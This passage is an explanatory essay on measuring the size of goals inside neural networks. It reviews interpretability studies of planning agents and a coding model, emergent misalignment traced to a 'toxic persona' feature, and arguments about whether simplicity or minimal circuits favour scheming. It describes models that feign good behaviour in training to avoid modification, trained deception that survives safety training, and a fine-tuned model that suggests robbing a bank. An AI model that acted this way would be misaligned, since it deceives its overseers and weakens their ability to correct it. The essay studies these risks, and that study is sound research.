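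The predictions for all the squares together form a plan, which grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bush and colleagues tested the plan by adding the probes' directions to the activations to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This worked in 90 to 99 percent of tests on the agent's own route and in 56 to 81 percent of tests on a box's route, depending on the layer. They described the search algorithm only qualitatively, from examples.

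Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of this design and sorted its 96 channels by hand:

| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Future paths of the boxes or the agent | 59 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

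Taufeeque and colleagues also explained part of the algorithm from the weights. Some kernels extend a path by one square at a time, and obstacles add negative values that travel back along the path and erase it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level.

Most of this machinery would be useful for almost any box-pushing goal. If a developer wanted the boxes in the corners instead of on the targets, they could probably keep the planner and change only the parts that mark destinations. The size of the goal could therefore be counted as 96 channels, 59 channels or some of the 8 that mark locations.

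The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training and generally takes short routes, but no channel represents this preference, and the path channels don't represent a route's length. The agent favors short routes because the kernels extend all paths at the same speed, so a shorter one usually connects a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. A count of channels would miss the preference for short routes, however much it affects behavior.

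They describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. They also argue that although language models are more complex networks than the agent, the algorithms researchers have explained in them are mostly simpler, as measured by the size of the causal graph. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to the size of a mechanism inside it.

### Goals that a language model reads from its prompt

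Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with 64 layers. Each prompt listed two to four subtasks, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose outputs, when copied from a prompt in one programming language to a prompt in another, could make the model start the first prompt's subtask in the second prompt's language.

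The model usually completed the next subtask when, among the heads from layer 20 up, only these 122 could read the subtask's description. It also usually completed the subtask when these 122 were blocked from reading the description, because other heads can take over, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small. Performance dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked a larger set of 250 heads.

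Neither 122 nor 250 is the size of a particular goal, because the same heads pass on whichever subtask comes next. Their outputs also helped to describe what the model was doing outside programming, though less reliably. The descriptions were right 36 percent of the time, averaged over 39 tasks in which the model had to infer a rule from examples. The information about which goal to pursue comes from the prompt. When Sen Sharma and colleagues made the 250 heads read another prompt's task description, the model switched to that prompt's next subtask about 94 percent of the time.

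The maze network takes no prompt, so its preference for cheese or corners must be in its weights. Learned goals like this are the ones developers most want to predict, but they are hard to study in realistic agents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes existing mechanistic work on agents as limited to toy environments or static settings.

### A persona that was already there

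Fine-tuning a language model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples contain insecure code or bad advice, the model can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

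To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning, then added each one's direction to the model's activations to find the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

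The count of 10 comes from a filter for the strongest effects, so it isn't an estimate of how many features the misalignment requires. The toxic persona feature alone was enough to distinguish the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, but no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's particular mix of bad behaviors. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI suggest that explaining how the features interact may require studying circuits. A persona is also less specific than a goal, since it can determine a style of answering without making the model pursue any particular outcome.

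A complete count of these features would still leave out most of what the persona depends on, including the model's knowledge of crime, medicine and human weaknesses. GPT-4o presumably learned both this knowledge and the persona from its original training text. The OpenAI researchers also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. They infer that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

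Fine-tuning experiments show how little has to be added. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in a model with 14 billion parameters using rank-1 adapters on just nine layers. A rank-1 adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of one column b and one row a:

W + ba

If W is 5,000 by 14,000, it has 70 million weights, but the adapter has only 19,000. Nine adapters of this size would have 171,000 weights, about 1 for every 80,000 parameters in the model. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that different harmful datasets change the weights in similar directions, which also fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already present.

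### Total size and added size

The total size of a goal is the size of all the machinery an agent uses to pursue it. The added size counts only the machinery the goal requires beyond what the network would have anyway. Goals can rank differently on these two measures.

Suppose both robots need 200 components for moving around and picking things up. A detector for round shapes takes 60 components, a detector for red takes 20, and connecting either one to the rest takes 2. Both robots also have to recognize round obstacles, so they need the shape detector whatever their goals are.

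| | Fetch the ball | Fetch the red thing |
|---|---|---|
| Components used to pursue the goal | 200 + 60 + 2 = 262 | 200 + 20 + 2 = 222 |
| Components added to a robot that detects shapes | 2 | 20 + 2 = 22 |
| Components in the whole robot | 262 | 282 |

The red goal is simpler by total size, but the ball goal is simpler by added size. The last row shows why added size is the relevant measure here. If training favors the smallest network that does everything it has to do, it favors the robot that fetches balls, which has 262 components. If the robot didn't have to recognize round obstacles, the robot with the red goal would be smaller, with 222 components compared with 262.

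Kolmogorov complexity has a similar distinction between K(goal) and K(goal | network). In the second, the program that prints a description of the goal can also read the rest of the network. If the network already represents an idea, pointing to it may take only a few bits, even if defining it from scratch would take millions. For example, choosing one of the 2.1 million features in OpenAI's SAE takes about 21 bits.

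Added size is harder to measure than total size because it depends on what the network would contain without the goal. We can't tell this from one trained network, because the shape detector looks the same whether it developed to detect obstacles or balls. We could train a second robot on everything except fetching and see which detectors it develops. The comparison is easier for fine-tuning because the original model is available.

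The answer can also change during training. A robot might learn to detect red before it learns to detect round shapes, so the red goal could add less size than the round goal early on and more later. If the robot starts to pursue red things early, it may keep doing so as long as this earns full reward.

### Does simplicity favor deceptive goals?

A model might behave well in training because it has the goal its developers intended. Or it might have a different goal, understand that it is in training, and behave well so that the developers won't change it. Researchers call the second possibility scheming or deceptive alignment.

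Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, argues that simplicity could favor scheming. Many goals would give a model a reason to behave well during training, but only a narrow range would match what the developers want, so the simplest goal in the larger group is likely to be simpler than the intended one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in 2023 and expected any advantage in simplicity to be small, because a capable model would already have the concepts needed for either kind of goal. He also noted that a scheming model has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well.

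In the terms used here, Carlsmith's first point is that the two goals may have very different total sizes but similar added sizes. His second point is that a goal with a short description can still require a lot of computation each time the model acts on it.

How much a difference of a few bits matters depends on how strongly training favors simplicity. Hubinger uses the universal prior, which gives a program of n bits probability 2⁻ⁿ, as if each bit were chosen by a coin flip. A goal that takes 10 fewer bits to describe is then 1,024 times as probable. But the choice of programming language can easily change the length of a description by more than 10 bits, and nobody has shown that training follows such a prior.

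In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the related argument that scheming is likely simply because so many goals lead to it. They said the same logic implies that neural networks should almost always fail on new data, because the vast majority of functions that fit the training examples don't generalize, yet in practice networks often generalize well. Hubinger replied that we should count programs instead of functions. A function that memorizes arbitrary answers needs a long program, so it gets a tiny share of the probability.

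Belrose answered that deep learning doesn't resemble choosing random programs, and that "simple" means nothing until we specify a prior. Hubinger defended the formal model as a way to avoid errors of logic but accepted that its assumptions could be wrong. They therefore disagree partly about which measure of simplicity describes training. Candidates include program length, parameter norm and the local learning coefficient.

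Hubinger also cites experiments in which language models that had learned to reason deceptively were given safety training. Large models kept this reasoning, while small ones lost it. Critics objected that the researchers had deliberately trained the deception into the models. The experiments are evidence that deceptive reasoning can survive training once it exists, but much weaker evidence about whether training would produce it in the first place.

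### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

A Boolean circuit uses each gate once, so its size measures the amount of computation as well as the complexity of the instructions. A program can check a million options with a short loop, but a circuit needs gates for every check. Unlike penalizing program length, penalizing circuit size therefore discourages long internal searches.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an unwanted optimizer, which he called a daemon. He suspected it could not. Suppose a circuit uses 950 gates to make a prediction and 50 to work out that predicting well serves its own goal. Removing the 50 gates and always making the prediction would give a smaller circuit that could not choose to stop predicting well.

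This intuition is hard to turn into a proof. There may be no efficient way to separate the optimizer's reasoning from the useful computation, so a proof would have to show that a smaller circuit exists without constructing it. Some problems also require an agent by definition. For example, the smallest circuit that predicts an opponent's moves may have to simulate the opponent. Christiano expected that any theorem would have to exclude such problems.

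Wei Dai raised another objection, using human evolution as an example. Working out every action from the goal of having many descendants would take an enormous amount of computation, so a small circuit might do better by directly pursuing tasty food and friends. It would continue to pursue them in new environments where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and limited his claim to optimizers that perform well only as a means to some other end. So even if the claim is true, small circuits could still have the wrong goals, such as going to the corner instead of the cheese.

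In 2019, Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive. Suppose that solving each of 1,000 tasks directly takes 500 gates, or 500,000 in total, while a general search that finds a solution to any of them takes 20,000. The smallest circuit for the whole set then performs the search. If the search returns a deceptive solution to even one task, the circuit is deceptive on that task. Drawing one of the 1,000 tasks at random and then solving it is itself a single task, so the smallest circuit for a single task can also be deceptive.

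The argument assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by searching, and that its search sometimes finds something deceptive. A commenter noted that the formal proof uses nothing specific to deception, so it would work for any other property. The commenter also showed that the converse is trivial, because a single task is already a set of tasks. The proof therefore shows that two open questions are equivalent, and the case for deception depends on how plausible the premises are. Hubinger agreed that the proof applies beyond deception, and said that the discussion of search was meant to make the premises plausible.

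Christiano later called this a reasonably convincing negative answer to his original question. He then asked whether minimizing circuit size is itself the cause of the problem, since in Hubinger's example the deception comes from the search inside the circuit. He suggested that this inner search might be safe too if it also penalized computation, but he considered it unclear whether this would work.

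Interpretability counts don't directly test any of these claims. The minimal circuits in the argument must include every gate needed to solve the whole problem, while a published circuit for a language model reproduces one behavior on selected prompts, often with other parts of the model still running. Even a perfect count would have to measure the right quantity, which is the amount of computation for Christiano's question and the number of bits the goal adds for Hubinger's simplicity argument.

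### Two rival goals in one maze

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) compared two goals in a maze task in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, using the local learning coefficient, λ, instead of a count of parts. They trained networks to find cheese on an open grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

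The networks typically went through three stages, and λ rose sharply at each transition. These are the averages for 25 networks:

| What the network does | Average λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Goes to the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

By this measure, seeking the cheese is more complex than seeking the corner. The ranking also agrees with an earlier finding, which Elliott and colleagues cite, that networks trained only with the cheese in the corner learn to go to the corner.

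Their theory relates λ to what an idealized learner will prefer after n episodes. If G is a policy's regret, meaning how far its average reward falls below the best possible, the learner prefers the policy with the lower value of

nG + λ log n

The first term grows faster, so the learner eventually prefers the policy with less regret, but it can prefer a simpler one for a while. With the averages in the table, the cheese policy's λ is about 203 higher than the corner policy's. If the corner policy had a regret of 0.1 and the cheese policy had none, the learner would prefer the corner policy until about 20,000 episodes. If both had the same regret, it would always prefer the simpler policy.

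These estimates don't cover the equal-regret case, which is the one that matters when two goals fit the same training data. Elliott and colleagues measured λ on data where the cheese was often outside the corner, so the two policies earned different rewards. If the cheese were always in the corner, the weights that guide the network to cheese elsewhere could change without affecting the reward, so they should no longer add to λ. The gap of 203 might then shrink or disappear.

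The coefficient λ also depends on more than the goal. During the last stage, λ gradually fell while the policy stayed about the same, so two networks with the same goal can have different values of λ. Elliott and colleagues add that the relationship between their idealized learner and ordinary gradient descent is still an open problem.

Mini and colleagues counted components for only one of the two goals, while Elliott and colleagues measured both goals but on data that favored one. To compare two goals that fit the same data, researchers could train many networks with the cheese always in the corner, then move the cheese and sort the networks by where they go. They could then estimate λ for both groups on the original training data and count the components behind each goal, using the same ablation method and faithfulness threshold.
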